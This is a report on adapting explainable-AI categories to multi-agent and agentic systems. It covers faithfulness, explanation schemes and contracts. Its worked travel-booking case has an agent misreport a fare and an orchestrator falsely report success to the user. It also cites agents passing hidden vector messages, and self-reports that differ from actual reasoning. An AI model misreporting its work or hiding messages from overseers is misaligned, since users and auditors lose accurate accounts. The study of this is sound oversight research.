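# Adapting and validating explanation categories for multi-agent and agentic AI systems

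## What the explanation categories mean and what kind of system they now have to describe

Explainable AI is a branch of machine-learning research that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. For most of the past decade, it dealt with single predictions. A model takes one input, such as a patient's symptoms or the text of a job advertisement, and produces one output, such as a diagnosis or a label, and the explanation connects the two. Researchers classify these explanations using a few standard distinctions, mainly intrinsic versus post hoc and local versus global.

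A growing share of AI systems do not fit that picture. In an agentic system, one or more language models (models trained to produce text) pursue a goal over several steps, calling software tools and keeping track of what has happened so far. In a multi-agent system, two or more such agents exchange messages or share a memory. People who have to explain why one of these systems failed still use the old explanation categories, and it isn't obvious that they fit. Checking this requires exact definitions of the categories first, then a clear description of the new systems.

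### The standard categories

An intrinsic explanation is one that a person can read directly from the part of the system that produces the behaviour. The usual example is a small decision tree, a model that classifies a case through a fixed series of questions, such as whether a patient's temperature is above 38 degrees and whether they have a cough. The path through the branches to the answer is both the explanation and exactly what the model did. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of an online textbook on interpretable machine learning, reserves the phrase "entirely interpretable" for the simplest models, such as very short trees and very sparse linear regressions. Larger models of the same kinds are interpretable in a weaker sense. For example, a person can look up any single coefficient in a regression with hundreds of them, but can't take them all in at once.

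A post hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure run on an existing model. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) traces the split between intrinsic and post hoc explanation to two rival beliefs. One is that a model can be explained faithfully only if it was designed for that purpose. The other is that even a black box, a model whose inner workings people cannot follow, can be explained, although this may be very hard. The label "post hoc" describes the explanation, not the model. *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods*, an earlier version of the textbook chapter, points out that post hoc methods also work on intrinsically interpretable models, so one decision tree can have explanations of both kinds.

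A local explanation covers one particular decision. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a widely used method for producing local explanations, and illustrated it with a model that predicts flu. For one patient, LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. LIME makes many altered copies of the patient's record x by switching features off at random, runs the original model f on each copy, and gives more weight to the copies closest to x. It then fits a simple model g, typically a weighted sum of a few features, to those outputs. Formally, it picks the g that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L measures how badly g imitates f near x, πₓ weights each copy by its closeness to x, and Ω penalises complexity in g.

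SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), also divides up a single prediction. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that splits a joint result among participants by averaging what each adds to every possible group. The features are the participants, and their shares, plus a baseline φ₀, add up to the prediction: f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₖ. A theorem shows that only one set of shares satisfies three fairly natural axioms. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that this holds only after someone chooses a value function, the rule for what the model would have predicted if it had only some of the features. The theorem doesn't determine that choice. Filling in a missing temperature with the average patient's can give different shares from filling it in with a healthy person's, and both sets are Shapley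 values.

A global explanation describes how a model behaves in general. The standard example is a partial dependence plot. To show how a diagnostic model responds to age, the plot's maker sets every patient's age in the dataset to 30, averages the model's predictions, repeats this for each other age, and plots the averages. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a feature can matter a great deal overall but hardly at all for a particular patient, or the reverse. The two levels still inform each other. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME's explanation of a single post put the weight on words like "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The local explanation revealed a fault in the whole model,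 and the count over the dataset showed its extent.

*Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (Rosenfeld and Richardson, 2019) formally defines a global explanation as one that accounts for all the outcomes in a set T that the model was trained to predict, and a local explanation as one that accounts for a specific outcome t in T. These definitions work well when the outcomes are "flu" and "not flu", but they assume that somebody can list the outcomes and tell them apart.

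The third distinction is between model-agnostic methods, which need only a model's inputs and outputs, and model-specific methods, which use its internals. SHAP has versions of both kinds. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) lists KernelSHAP, which estimates the shares for any model by weighted linear regression, alongside LinearSHAP and DeepSHAP, which use the structure of particular model types. For language-model agents, the contract often determines which kind can be used, because a company that rents a model over the internet receives only text and cannot inspect the weights.

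The boundaries between these categories were never sharp, even before agents, which may blur them further. Linear regression, for example, is the textbook intrinsic model, but its coefficients also give Shapley values, which are usually classed as model-agnostic and post hoc. A feature's Shapley value in a linear regression is its coefficient times its value, minus the average of that product over the data. *Methods Overview* gives this as one of several cases where the categories overlap, and advises readers to accept the ambiguity.

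### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

A correctly categorized explanation can still be false. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output) from its plausibility (how convincing people find it). They imagine a tool that highlights words in a text to explain a classifier's decision. The tool highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users come to trust the decisions with sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task. The tool would therefore pass a test of user performance, even though its highlights have nothing to do with how the classifier works.

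They conclude that human ratings of an explanation should not be used to test its faithfulness, because people who could judge that by eye would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. One alternative is to intervene by erasing the words that the explanation ranks highest and checking whether the decision changes.

Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation simpler than the model loses some information, so a critic can always find an input on which the two differ. It is more useful to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. Intrinsic explanations can be unfaithful too. Attention weights, the numbers a neural network uses to weigh parts of its input, may not directly show which words mattered, though many researchers once assumed they did. Madsen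 and colleagues explain that in the classic designs, a recurrent network mixes the words together before the weights apply, so a large weight at the fifth position need not mean that the fifth word was important.

Rosenfeld and Richardson use a separate term, justification, for an argument that a user should accept a decision, which need not reflect how the system reached it. Language models write justifications fluently on request, which is one reason to be careful with an agent's account of its own reasons.

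### From one prediction to a run

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes agents as typically "just LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop" (LLM stands for large language model). A well-known form of the loop comes from *ReAct* (2022), a prompting method in which the model repeatedly writes a thought, takes an action and reads the resulting observation. Unlike a tool call, which can change things outside the agent and return an observation, a thought has no outside effect and so returns no observation.

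Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, put the contrast with older systems into symbols. A static predictor is a fixed mapping, y = f(x). A run of an agent is a trajectory,

τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, sₙ),

in which sₜ is the agent's internal state at step t, aₜ the action it takes, and oₜ the observation it receives. The internal state is whatever the agent has to work with at that moment: the task, the conversation so far, any plan or stored notes. In the simplest designs the next state is just the old one with the latest action and observation added at the end. Success and failure belong to the whole sequence. That is a real change from y = f(x), because a run can go wrong even though most of its steps, each taken with the state the agent had at the time, look perfectly reasonable.

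In this report, s always means the agent's internal state, but other papers use the letter differently. In *GABench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that analyse graphs, s means the state of the environment, and the task instruction has its own symbol. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) leaves states out of the trajectory and writes a separate reasoning trace before each action. This report treats a reasoning trace as an action with an empty observation, as *ReAct* does.

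Most of these papers model the agent as acting in a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of acting on incomplete information. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) notes that the agent acts on its observation history and cannot see the environment's state directly. For example, an airline's database may hold the true conditions of a fare, but the agent has only what its tool returned. The paper also distinguishes the decision state sₜ from the hidden representations that the model computes from it, layer by layer. An execution trace, the ordered record of a run's messages, tool calls, tool outputs and changes of state, normally contains the text but not those internal computations.

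### What several agents add

*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes single agents and teams with one formal loop. Each agent i follows its own policy, πᵢ, which turns an observation, the task and anything retrieved from memory into an action. Its observation depends on the part of the history visible to it. Sending a message is one kind of action, alongside calling a tool or writing a plan. One agent's action can therefore be another agent's observation, and often the message is all the second agent gets. Builders also tend to give the agents different roles, so that one searches and another books or reviews, and no single agent needs to see the whole job.

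Shared memory is a second channel between agents. Hu and colleagues divide it into three operations. Formation selects what looks useful from raw material, such as tool outputs and partial plans, and turns it into candidate entries. Evolution merges entries, resolves conflicts between them and discards some. Retrieval fetches entries for a particular decision. A fact can be lost during any of these operations. Because memory can persist between tasks, something one agent wrote last week may affect what a different agent does today.

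Many multi-agent systems have an orchestrator, a central model that breaks the task down, delegates the pieces to worker models and combines their results. Anthropic distinguishes workflows, in which code written in advance fixes the path through the models and tools, from agents that direct their own process. Anyone can read the order of a workflow's steps before the run begins, but an orchestrator that invents subtasks as it goes only sets the order during the run. Even in a workflow, reading the steps may not show what each one actually does. Madsen and colleagues discuss an older design with this problem, neural modular networks, which answer a question by assembling a small program such as find-max-num(filter(find())). The program is readable, but each function in it is a black-box network, with little guarantee that it does what its name suggests.

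Researchers already use these categories to explain systems that act over time. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward, a common taxonomy sorts explanations into intrinsic or post hoc and global or local (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026, *TREX*). An agent whose policy is a decision tree counts as intrinsically explainable, while a separate method applied to a trained neural network counts as post hoc. A global explanation describes a policy's overall patterns, and a local one explains why the agent took one action rather than another. Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019) applied "local" and "global" to agents that cooperate with people, and they describe the first agent explanations as raw reasoning traces, suited mainly to debugging. This precedent helps less with teams of agents. *TREX* explains one policy, and its method depends on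 training imitations of that policy with some of the behaviour left out. A team of language-model agents runs on several policies joined by free text, and whoever operates it often can't retrain any of them.

### A booking that goes wrong

Suppose a user asks a travel system for a refundable fare under $400. The system has three agents: an orchestrator, a search agent and a booking agent.

| Step | Agent | What happens | Place in the trajectory |
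|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orchestrator | Splits the task into searching and booking | Action (messages to the other agents) |
| 2 | Search agent | Its tool returns a $380 non-refundable fare and a $395 refundable one | Action (tool call), then observation |
| 3 | Search agent | Reports "$380, refundable" | Action, which the orchestrator observes |
| 4 | Orchestrator | Approves without checking | Action, which the booking agent observes |
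| 5 | Booking agent | Buys the ticket, which cannot be undone | Action on the outside world |
| 6 | Orchestrator | Reports success | Action (message to the user) |

After step 2, the search agent's state contains the right facts, but its message at step 3 combines the price of one fare with the conditions of the other. From then on, the orchestrator's state contains a nonexistent fare that meets both of the user's requirements. Approving it looks sensible on that evidence, although the orchestrator could have opened the tool's output and didn't. The booking agent does as instructed. Nothing in the environment prevented a good result, since the $395 fare was available. A user who reads only the final message cannot tell that it is false.

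Someone who asks why the user has a non-refundable ticket could get four different answers. The first is the message at step 3. The second is the missing check at step 4, which also explains many other bookings if the orchestrator never checks reports. The third is whatever the search agent writes when asked why it wrote "refundable". The fourth is a SHAP analysis of which words in the search agent's context made it more likely to write that word.

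The first of these is hard to categorize. The message entered the orchestrator's context and shaped what it did next, so reading it there looks like an intrinsic explanation. But an investigator has to find it in a log after the event, which looks post hoc. The explanation seems local because it concerns one run, yet it has to cover three agents and several steps to reach the purchase. It is unclear which category an explanation of this failure belongs to, or how anyone would know that the categories are good ones.

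## What to specify before sorting explanations, and the schemes proposed so far

The four answers to the question about the non-refundable ticket mostly explain different things, though they appear to compete. An engineer who has to repair the travel system needs to know about the message at step 3. A manager deciding whether to keep the system running may care more about the missing check at step 4. Nobody can assign an explanation to a category until they have specified what it explains and who will use it.

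### Five choices to make first

The explanation target is the event or pattern that someone wants explained. "Why does this user hold a non-refundable ticket?" is about one run, and "Why does this system keep buying the wrong tickets?" is about many. Even for a single run, the answer depends on what the event is compared with. Woodgate, Collins and colleagues, in *Re-Framing Transparency, Interpretability, and Explainability for Multi-Agent Systems*, describe counterfactual explanations as ones that compare an event with a case in which it didn't happen and pick out the factor that differs. Comparing the purchase with buying the $395 fare points to the false report, while comparing it with stopping to ask the user points to the orchestrator's readiness to approve.

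The audience matters because people use explanations for different tasks. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2026) values an explanation by how much it is expected to improve performance on a specified decision task. On this view, it makes little sense to ask how good an explanation is without naming a task. Knowing about step 3 helps the engineer a lot in choosing which agent's instructions to rewrite. The traveller may only be deciding whether to dispute the charge, and for that it is enough to know that the final message was false.

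The system boundary determines which models, tools, memories and people count as part of the system. If it includes only the booking agent, nothing went wrong inside the system, because the agent bought the fare that the orchestrator had approved. If it includes all three agents, the false report becomes an internal event that needs explaining. If it also includes the people who wrote the orchestrator's instructions, the explanation might be that none of them told it to check reports. Moving the boundary can also change the category an explanation belongs to.

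Somebody also has to specify which parts of the system are open to intervention. A company that rents its models can rewrite a prompt, block a message or add a check, but it can't change the weights. An explanation in terms of the model's internal representations may be correct but give that company nothing it can act on.

The last thing to specify is what the log records. If it contains only the messages between agents, an investigator sees "$380, refundable" and can't tell whether the tool returned a false condition or the search agent misreported a true one. In *Transparency in Agentic AI*, Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) propose that anything capable of influencing an agent's later behaviour should be observable to the people who need to see it. The standard is demanding, and they allow selective disclosure for privacy and security, but a log that met it would have included the tool's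 output.

### The case for writing the choices down

*Position: Multi-Agent Explainability Needs Contracts Before Methods* (ICML 2026) argues that researchers should specify such choices before developing a method. It analyzes 2,381 papers related to multi-agent systems from top machine-learning venues between 2021 and 2025. Of these, 65% specified no stakeholder (the person or group the explanation is for), 76% gave no quantitative bounds for evaluation, and 99% ignored auditability.

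The 2,381 papers are related to multi-agent systems, but some may not try to explain them. A paper about training robots to play football, for example, has no particular reason to name an audience for explanations. If many of the papers are like that, the percentages exaggerate how often explanation researchers omit these details. The percentages also depend on how strictly the coders read, since a paper that mentions "operators" once in its introduction could be counted either way. Still, the analysis suggests that the field has no shared habit of specifying these things.

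Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint about AI explainability research in general in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*. Based on an analysis of recent conference papers and a survey of practitioners, they argue that explanations rarely influence real workflows and that people often generate and then discard them. The causes they list include unclear problem formulations and underspecified evaluation objectives, which are much the same gaps.

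The contracts paper proposes two documents. One is a research contract with six elements: explanandum (the thing to be explained), stakeholder, intervention unit, evaluation bounds, adversarial context and auditability. An engineer might fill it in for the fare as follows, reading each term in its ordinary sense. The last row adds the system boundary, which isn't one of the six elements.

| Element | Entry for the fare example |
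|---|---|
| Explanandum | Why, in this run, the system bought the $380 non-refundable fare when a $395 refundable one was available |
| Stakeholder | The engineer who maintains the three agents |
| Intervention unit | A single message between agents; the models' weights are off limits |
| Evaluation bounds | With a correct message at step 3, the system must buy the refundable fare in at least 18 of 20 new runs |
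| Adversarial context | The engineer trusts the fare tool and assumes that nobody has planted text in its output |
| Auditability | A second engineer can check the result from the full trace, including tool outputs, model versions and settings |
| System boundary (added) | The three agents and their messages; the airline's database and the user are outside |

The numbers 18 and 20 are only examples, but the engineer has to specify some numbers. Otherwise, the engineer could rerun the system, see it buy the right fare in 11 of 20 runs, and call the explanation confirmed.

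Changing the stakeholder changes more than one row. If the travel company is explaining the purchase to the traveller, the intervention unit might be the traveller's own request or a refund claim. The adversarial context changes too, because the company has a reason to blame the airline, so the traveller would want evidence the company had no way to edit.

Investigators often can't fill in the first row at the start. The traveller has a message reporting success and may not learn the ticket's conditions until the trip falls through. Even the engineer may begin with a vague question and learn only from the log that the interesting event was a message. Investigators would then have to treat the contract as a draft and revise it. They should keep the earlier versions because an investigator who chooses the question after seeing the answer can make almost any explanation look good.

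### What the agents were supposed to do

The other document in the contracts paper, an agent contract, defines obligations, permissions, prohibitions, criteria for a violation, and chains of accountability. It provides a baseline against which to explain deviations. In the travel system, the search agent might be required to report the price and conditions of the same fare. It would violate the contract if the price and conditions it reported did not appear together in the tool's output. The booking agent might be allowed to buy any fare the orchestrator has approved.

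Under this contract, the message at step 3 is clearly a violation. The missing check at step 4 is a violation only if a clause requires the orchestrator to check reports. The booking agent didn't check the tool's output either, and no person at the company reviewed purchases. Any of these checks might have prevented the purchase, so a list of causes alone doesn't single out the orchestrator. Woodgate and colleagues observe that norms can guide causal explanation by highlighting deviations from them. If no clause required the orchestrator to check, it didn't deviate from a norm, and the better explanation may be that whoever wrote the contract left a gap in it.

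Agents can also keep to a contract and still produce a useless result. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) gives the example of a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates and destinations to match, so every booking could satisfy the clauses and the trip could still be unusable. A fare clause would have the same problem if it required only that the search agent report a price under $400 and a refund condition. A report of "$380, refundable" would comply even if it combined the price of one fare with the refund condition of another. The paper suggests using software agents to draft clauses, explain them in ordinary language, and search for cases that comply with a clause in a way nobody intended. The report combining two fares is one such case, and finding it would let the company tighten the clause before anyone bought a ticket.

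### Schemes that sort methods

Once the target, the audience and the rest are settled, the explanation still has to be assigned to a category. The most comprehensive scheme, by Raza and colleagues, sorts work on transparency along five axes: what to make transparent, why, how, when and for whom. Rosenfeld and Richardson had already organised explanations by questions in 2019, for systems that work with people. Their questions include why an explanation is needed, with answers ranging from "not helpful" to "critical", and whether to present it before, during or after the task.

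Raza and colleagues specify their axes for language-model agents. The "what" axis has seven kinds of object: goals, beliefs, plans, memory, tool inputs and outputs, policies, and outcomes. The "why" axis has six aims, including faithfulness, usefulness to the audience and auditability. The "when" axis distinguishes a system's design, its operation and the period after an outcome. The survey includes messages between agents only in an extension for multi-agent systems, which also adds a record of which agent made which decision and a graph linking actions, tools and agents.

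The "how" axis is the one that touches the old categories. It lists five families of mechanism:

- Intrinsic mechanisms build transparency into the agent's behaviour, for example through a structured reasoning trace or an explicit plan.
- Post hoc mechanisms produce an explanation afterwards, as SHAP does.
- Mechanistic ones examine or alter a model's internal representations.
- Operational ones are signed logs, records of where data came from, and the means to replay a run.
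- Social ones let people question an explanation, criticise it or contest the decision.

These five families can overlap, whereas intrinsic and post hoc are supposed to be mutually exclusive. If a researcher alters the search agent's activations to see which ones led it to write "refundable", the explanation is post hoc by the usual definition and mechanistic on this axis. If the traveller questions a SHAP chart through a chat window, the explanation is both post hoc and social. The families therefore work better as tags that can be combined than as separate categories. This reading fits Raza and colleagues' advice to use mechanistic and operational evidence to check an agent's built-in account of itself when faithfulness matters a lot.

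The scheme is most useful as a checklist for auditors. One of its tables lists what is required for each of the seven objects at each of the three stages. For tool calls, it requires a specification of interfaces and error handling at design time, a timestamped log during the run, and the inputs, outputs and errors in the final record. An auditor who checked that row before the travel system's launch would have noticed if nobody was storing the output at step 2. The scheme is less helpful for borderline explanations because it has no rule for choosing between two families that both seem to fit. Raza and colleagues also present no new empirical validation of the scheme.

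Chaduvula and colleagues start from existing explanation methods, which they group into nine families by what each method explains and the kind of artefact it produces (such as a chart, trace or list of alternatives). For each family, they describe its role with static models and what else it would need for agents. For instance, a counterfactual explanation of a static model finds a minimal change to the input that would alter the prediction. For an agent, it would have to cover alternative plans, tool calls and branches over time.

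This is most useful to an engineer who has a tool and wants to know whether it is adequate. Chaduvula and colleagues think that attribution for a single step can be informative, but only alongside the actions the agent could have taken, the state that conditioned its choice, and a way to combine single-step explanations into an account of the run. For example, the SHAP analysis of the words in the search agent's context might show that "refundable" in the second fare's entry made the agent more likely to write "refundable", but it wouldn't show why the orchestrator accepted the report. The nine families also don't include a separate one for communication between agents, and the paper's experiments used tool-using agents rather than teams.

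### Putting the evidence in a packet

Both groups also propose a standard format called the Minimal Explanation Packet. The version by Chaduvula and colleagues has three parts: the explanation itself (the artefact), the evidence and context that support it, and signals of how reliable it is. They give a general example of an agent booking a flight, and the fare case fits the format easily. The artefact is an annotated trace showing that the search agent combined two fares at step 3 and that the orchestrator approved the result. The evidence is the user's request, the tool's output, the messages and the purchase record. As reliability signals, the engineer might include a judge's finding that the reported fare was inconsistent with earlier observations, and the result of replaying the run.

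Raza and colleagues describe a longer packet with a plan summary, references to evidence, tool traces, any triggered guardrails, cryptographic signatures and an estimate of the resources used. They also set out a check that a decision must pass before release. A decision fails if the packet is unsigned or doesn't match the hash of the trace (a short code that changes if anyone edits the trace), if the trace agrees too little with the plan, or if a measure of unfairness is too high. A failure triggers a flag, a notice to a human and a rollback.

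The fare would probably get through that gate. The log is authentic, so its signatures and hash are valid, but they only protect against tampering and don't test whether the messages in the log are true. The agents also followed the plan, which was to search and then book. Comparing the message at step 3 with the tool's output would reveal the error, but that comparison isn't one of the gate's listed tests. Elsewhere, the survey describes a related check, in which an evaluator verifies that the sources an agent cites match the documents it retrieved. A travel company could write a similar check for fares.

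The shorter packet seems better for debugging because an engineer can assemble it for a single failure without special infrastructure. The longer one suits auditors and regulators, who may not trust the company that supplies the log.

### Schemes that start from the observer

Woodgate and colleagues use four dimensions to sort the situations in which someone needs to understand a system. The epistemic dimension is the observer's standpoint, which may be inside or outside the system and may take in the whole system or just the interactions within it. The functional dimension covers the system's properties and decision-making mechanisms. The social dimension covers who is involved, including whether they are individuals or groups. The temporal dimension covers whether the phenomenon is past, present or future, and whether the observer has to update their understanding as the system changes.

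This scheme has the advantage that the observer can be another agent. For example, we can treat the search agent's report as an explanation to the orchestrator of what the tool found. Woodgate and colleagues require a useful explanation to be true and to either reduce the receiver's uncertainty or improve its predictions. The report at step 3 reduced uncertainty, since the orchestrator stopped looking, but it fails their test because it was false. Most of the other schemes barely cover explanations that agents give each other during a run, even though those are the ones that can still change the outcome.

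The social dimension also affects what kind of explanation suits a team. Woodgate and colleagues distinguish aggregate groups, whose members only share a label, from groups that plan and act jointly. They suggest explaining joint action through the group's intentions. The three travel agents share a plan, so they seem to be a joint group. Their intention to buy a refundable fare explains why they searched for one, but not why they ended up with a nonrefundable one. To explain failures, an investigator will usually need the causal history as well.

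The scheme therefore suits people designing teams of humans and agents, who must decide what each member should be told and when. It is less useful to an engineer diagnosing a failed run, because it doesn't lead to a particular method.

*A Multi-level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agents* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2026, presented at AAMAS) instead proposes three levels of explanation based on the observer's job. BDI stands for belief, desire and intention, an architecture in which agents work with explicit beliefs, goals and intentions. The implementation level, for developers, describes events in terms of the programming language. The design level, for designers, uses the concepts of the agent's architecture. The domain level, for end users and experts in the field, describes events in terms of what the system is supposed to achieve.

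Each level has its own set of events and an explanation function, which links an event to the events that caused it. Mapping functions build higher-level events from lower-level ones. In the fare example, one log would yield three descriptions. A developer might read that the orchestrator's process received a message, a designer would read that the orchestrator came to believe there was a refundable $380 fare, and a user would read that the ticket doesn't meet the requirement.

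The rule for explaining an event at the design level is definite: find the closest related event that caused it. An intention explains an action, and a goal explains an intention. But this requires a log that records intentions. The software that runs a BDI agent creates them explicitly, whereas a language-model agent leaves only text from which someone would have to infer them. Yan and colleagues think their framework could extend to language-model agents, but so far their prototype covers only the implementation and design levels, and it explains individual agents. Starting from the purchase, it would work back through the booking agent's intention and goal and at best reach the orchestrator's instruction, which came two messages after the mistake.

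### How much of the system to include

Roth, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Systems*, call for explanations of whole systems rather than of what they call monolithic models. These would include which tools a system used, how it used them, and how execution traces from outside the model causally influenced its behaviour. This single distinction isn't much of a sorting scheme, but it would rule out some tempting answers. For example, even a perfect account of how the search agent's model came to write "refundable" would explain only that model, not the whole system.

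In *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion and call for oversight at three stages of the system's life cycle: goal formation, interaction with the environment and evaluation of outcomes. They also want developers to build in transparency from the start instead of diagnosing failures afterwards. Comparing papers requires care because they use "agentic" differently. Zhu and colleagues' definitions mostly reserve "agentic system" for several coordinated agents, while Raza and colleagues also use "agentic" for one agent with tools.

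A system-level explanation should still identify the role of each part. "The team failed to transmit the refund conditions" is true of the whole system but doesn't identify what to fix. Raza and colleagues therefore ask for attribution at the level of the team, the agent and the tool. In the fare example, the tool was not at fault, the search agent made the false report, and the team had no step to catch it.

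Another way to widen the scope is to compare several views of the same agents. *TriEx* (2026) explains language-model agents in strategy games from three views, one of which is a third-person audit against reference signals from the game. The comparison revealed systematic mismatches between the agents' statements, beliefs and actions. Such an audit is easier in a game because the environment supplies the reference signals. In the travel system, the tool's output could serve as the reference for the fare, but many tasks have no equivalent.

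### One explanation under several labels

We can compare the schemes directly using the explanation that points to the search agent's message at step 3. An engineer reached this explanation after the run by comparing the message with the tool's output in the log.

| Scheme | What it sorts | Where this explanation falls | Who benefits most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raza and colleagues | Transparency work, by five questions | Tool output and messages; for faithfulness and auditability; operational; after the outcome; for developers | Auditors and regulators |
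| Chaduvula and colleagues | Methods, by target and artefact | Reasoning traces and interaction logs, used post hoc | Engineers choosing or adapting a method |
| Woodgate and colleagues | The observer's situation | A human outside the system examining a past interaction between agents | Designers of human-agent teams |
| Yan and colleagues | Descriptions, by the reader's role | A message, a false belief or an unmet requirement, depending on the level | Developers and designers of BDI agents |
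| Roth and colleagues | Explanations, by scope | System level, if it follows the message through to the purchase | Anyone deciding how much to explain |

Most of these entries are compatible. An explanation can concern a past interaction, serve a developer and cover the whole system, because those labels describe different aspects of it. Schemes conflict when they classify the same aspect differently. Raza and colleagues treat log-based evidence and research on a model's internal mechanisms each as a family separate from post hoc methods, whereas Chaduvula and colleagues class both their own log-based diagnostics and research on internal mechanisms as post hoc. Woodgate and colleagues use "intrinsic" in two senses. They first explain the usual contrast between intrinsic and post hoc, and later apply "intrinsic" to properties that belong to the system, whether or not anyone can get an explanation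 from them.

The sharpest conflict is over reasoning traces. Raza and colleagues classify structured reasoning traces as intrinsic, while Chaduvula and colleagues describe most techniques for eliciting such traces as post hoc. The two papers share four authors, so it's unlikely that the groups were unaware of each other's work. The intrinsic label is reasonable because the agent writes the trace as part of the run, and the text feeds into what it does next. But the trace is also the agent's report about itself and can differ from whatever drove the action, which supports calling it post hoc.

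## Deciding whether an explanation is intrinsic or post hoc

People disagree over reasoning traces partly because they ask whether an explanation is intrinsic or post hoc only once, for the whole system. An agentic system contains models, ordinary software and rules for passing messages, and a person can often read the software and rules even when the models are opaque. It makes more sense to ask the question separately at each level.

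### Model, program and protocol

The language model turns one text into another using billions of numerical weights that nobody can read as reasons. An ordinary program around it assembles the text the model receives, carries out its tool calls, stores notes and determines when to stop. The protocol specifies when each agent runs, what it may send and which agents receive it.

Suppose the travel company has written its protocol as a workflow graph, in which searching leads to approval and approval to booking. The software follows this graph, so the graph is an intrinsic explanation of why the booking came after the approval. It doesn't explain why the orchestrator approved the fare, because a model made that decision at one of the graph's nodes.

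The program level is easy to overlook, but examining it can settle questions that would otherwise need an experiment. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) point out in *Computation, Not Memory* that the standard chat templates for the open-weight model families Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 remove earlier reasoning from the prompt at each new turn. Under those defaults, the reasoning an agent wrote at its second turn can affect its fifth only through something that stayed in the prompt, such as a command or a reply.

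Some systems are readable at one level but not at another. *Thoughts without Thinking* (Manuvinakurike, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline in which a planning model writes a plan and software converts it into a sequence of calls to other agents. Once the planner has written the plan for a given question, anyone can read the sequence, but not why the planner chose it.

To classify an explanation, we should first name the behaviour to be explained, then ask whether the artefact helped to produce that behaviour and whether a person can read it directly. If both answers are yes, the explanation is intrinsic at that level. It doesn't matter when the person reads it. A doctor who looks up a decision tree a week after the diagnosis is still reading the model that produced the diagnosis. Similarly, the message from step 3 doesn't become post hoc when someone finds it in a log, although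 a report that somebody assembles from the log would be post hoc.

| Artefact | Where it belongs | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow graph | Protocol | Intrinsic | The software follows it when it orders the steps. A diagram that someone draws from logs afterwards is post hoc |
| Routing rule | Program or protocol | Intrinsic if it is code | The code makes the choice. If a model picks the route, people can read the choice but not what led to it |
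| Reasoning trace | Model output that the program feeds back | Intrinsic for later actions that depend on it; a self-report about the model | Later steps may use the text, but it may omit what drove them |
| Message between agents | Protocol | Intrinsic for the receiver's action, if the receiver used it; a self-report about the sender | The receiver acts on it, but it may misstate what the sender had |
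| Answer to "why did you do that?" | Model output after the action | Post hoc | The agent writes it too late to have influenced the action |
| Summary by an auditing agent | A separate model | Post hoc | The auditor builds it from the record |
| Activation probe | A separate classifier applied to the model | Post hoc | Researchers train it to decode the model's internal activations |

An artefact can change category when the behaviour being explained changes. For example, if the auditing agent can stop purchases, its summary helps produce every stopped purchase. An agent's answer to "why did you do that?" about one booking may also stay in its memory and influence the next. The answer would then help cause the second booking, though it is still a post hoc explanation of the first.

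Both questions are necessary because the answer can be yes to one and no to the other. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026), the agents send each other vectors, which are lists of numbers, instead of text. On a synthetic task, the right message raised the receiver's accuracy from 8.6% to 72.9%, and a message from an example with a different answer lowered it to 9.3%. Replacing the fact that the sender held changed the receiver's answer in 89.4% of cases. These messages affect behaviour, but a person who intercepts one sees only numbers. Explaining it requires a separate decoding method, so the explanation is post hoc.

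Activation probes have the opposite problem. A probe can give a readable and accurate account of information in the model without showing that the model used it. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that had to fetch a key and pass through a locked door in a small text maze. Before the model did any reasoning, the probes detected whether it had the key, with 100% accuracy on states not used in training. But editing the model's activations gave only limited control over its next move.

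### Text that is both a cause and a report

Raza and colleagues treat an agent's own reasoning as intrinsic. *Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2025) similarly lists "self-rationalizing outputs" among the methods that build interpretability into a model.

Such text is available to the model when it acts, but it may have no effect, and text that does have an effect may still be a false account of why the model wrote it. The message "$380, refundable" can support two different explanations. The first is that the orchestrator approved the fare because it received this message. To check this, we only need to know whether the orchestrator relied on the message, not whether the message was true. The second is that the search agent sent the message because it took the $380 fare to be refundable.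 This explanation treats the message as the agent's account of its own reasoning, which might be wrong. The agent may have matched the fares correctly and then produced a phrase that commonly follows a price.

So Raza and colleagues' label fits the first kind of explanation, and Chaduvula and colleagues' label fits the second. We need an experiment to find out whether anything later depended on a trace or message, because we can't tell by reading it.

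### Altering the text

The experiment is to change or remove the text and see whether later behaviour changes in the way the text implies. An investigator can do it as follows:

1. Choose a passage and write down what should happen if the agent relies on it, and what should happen instead if one claim in it is different.
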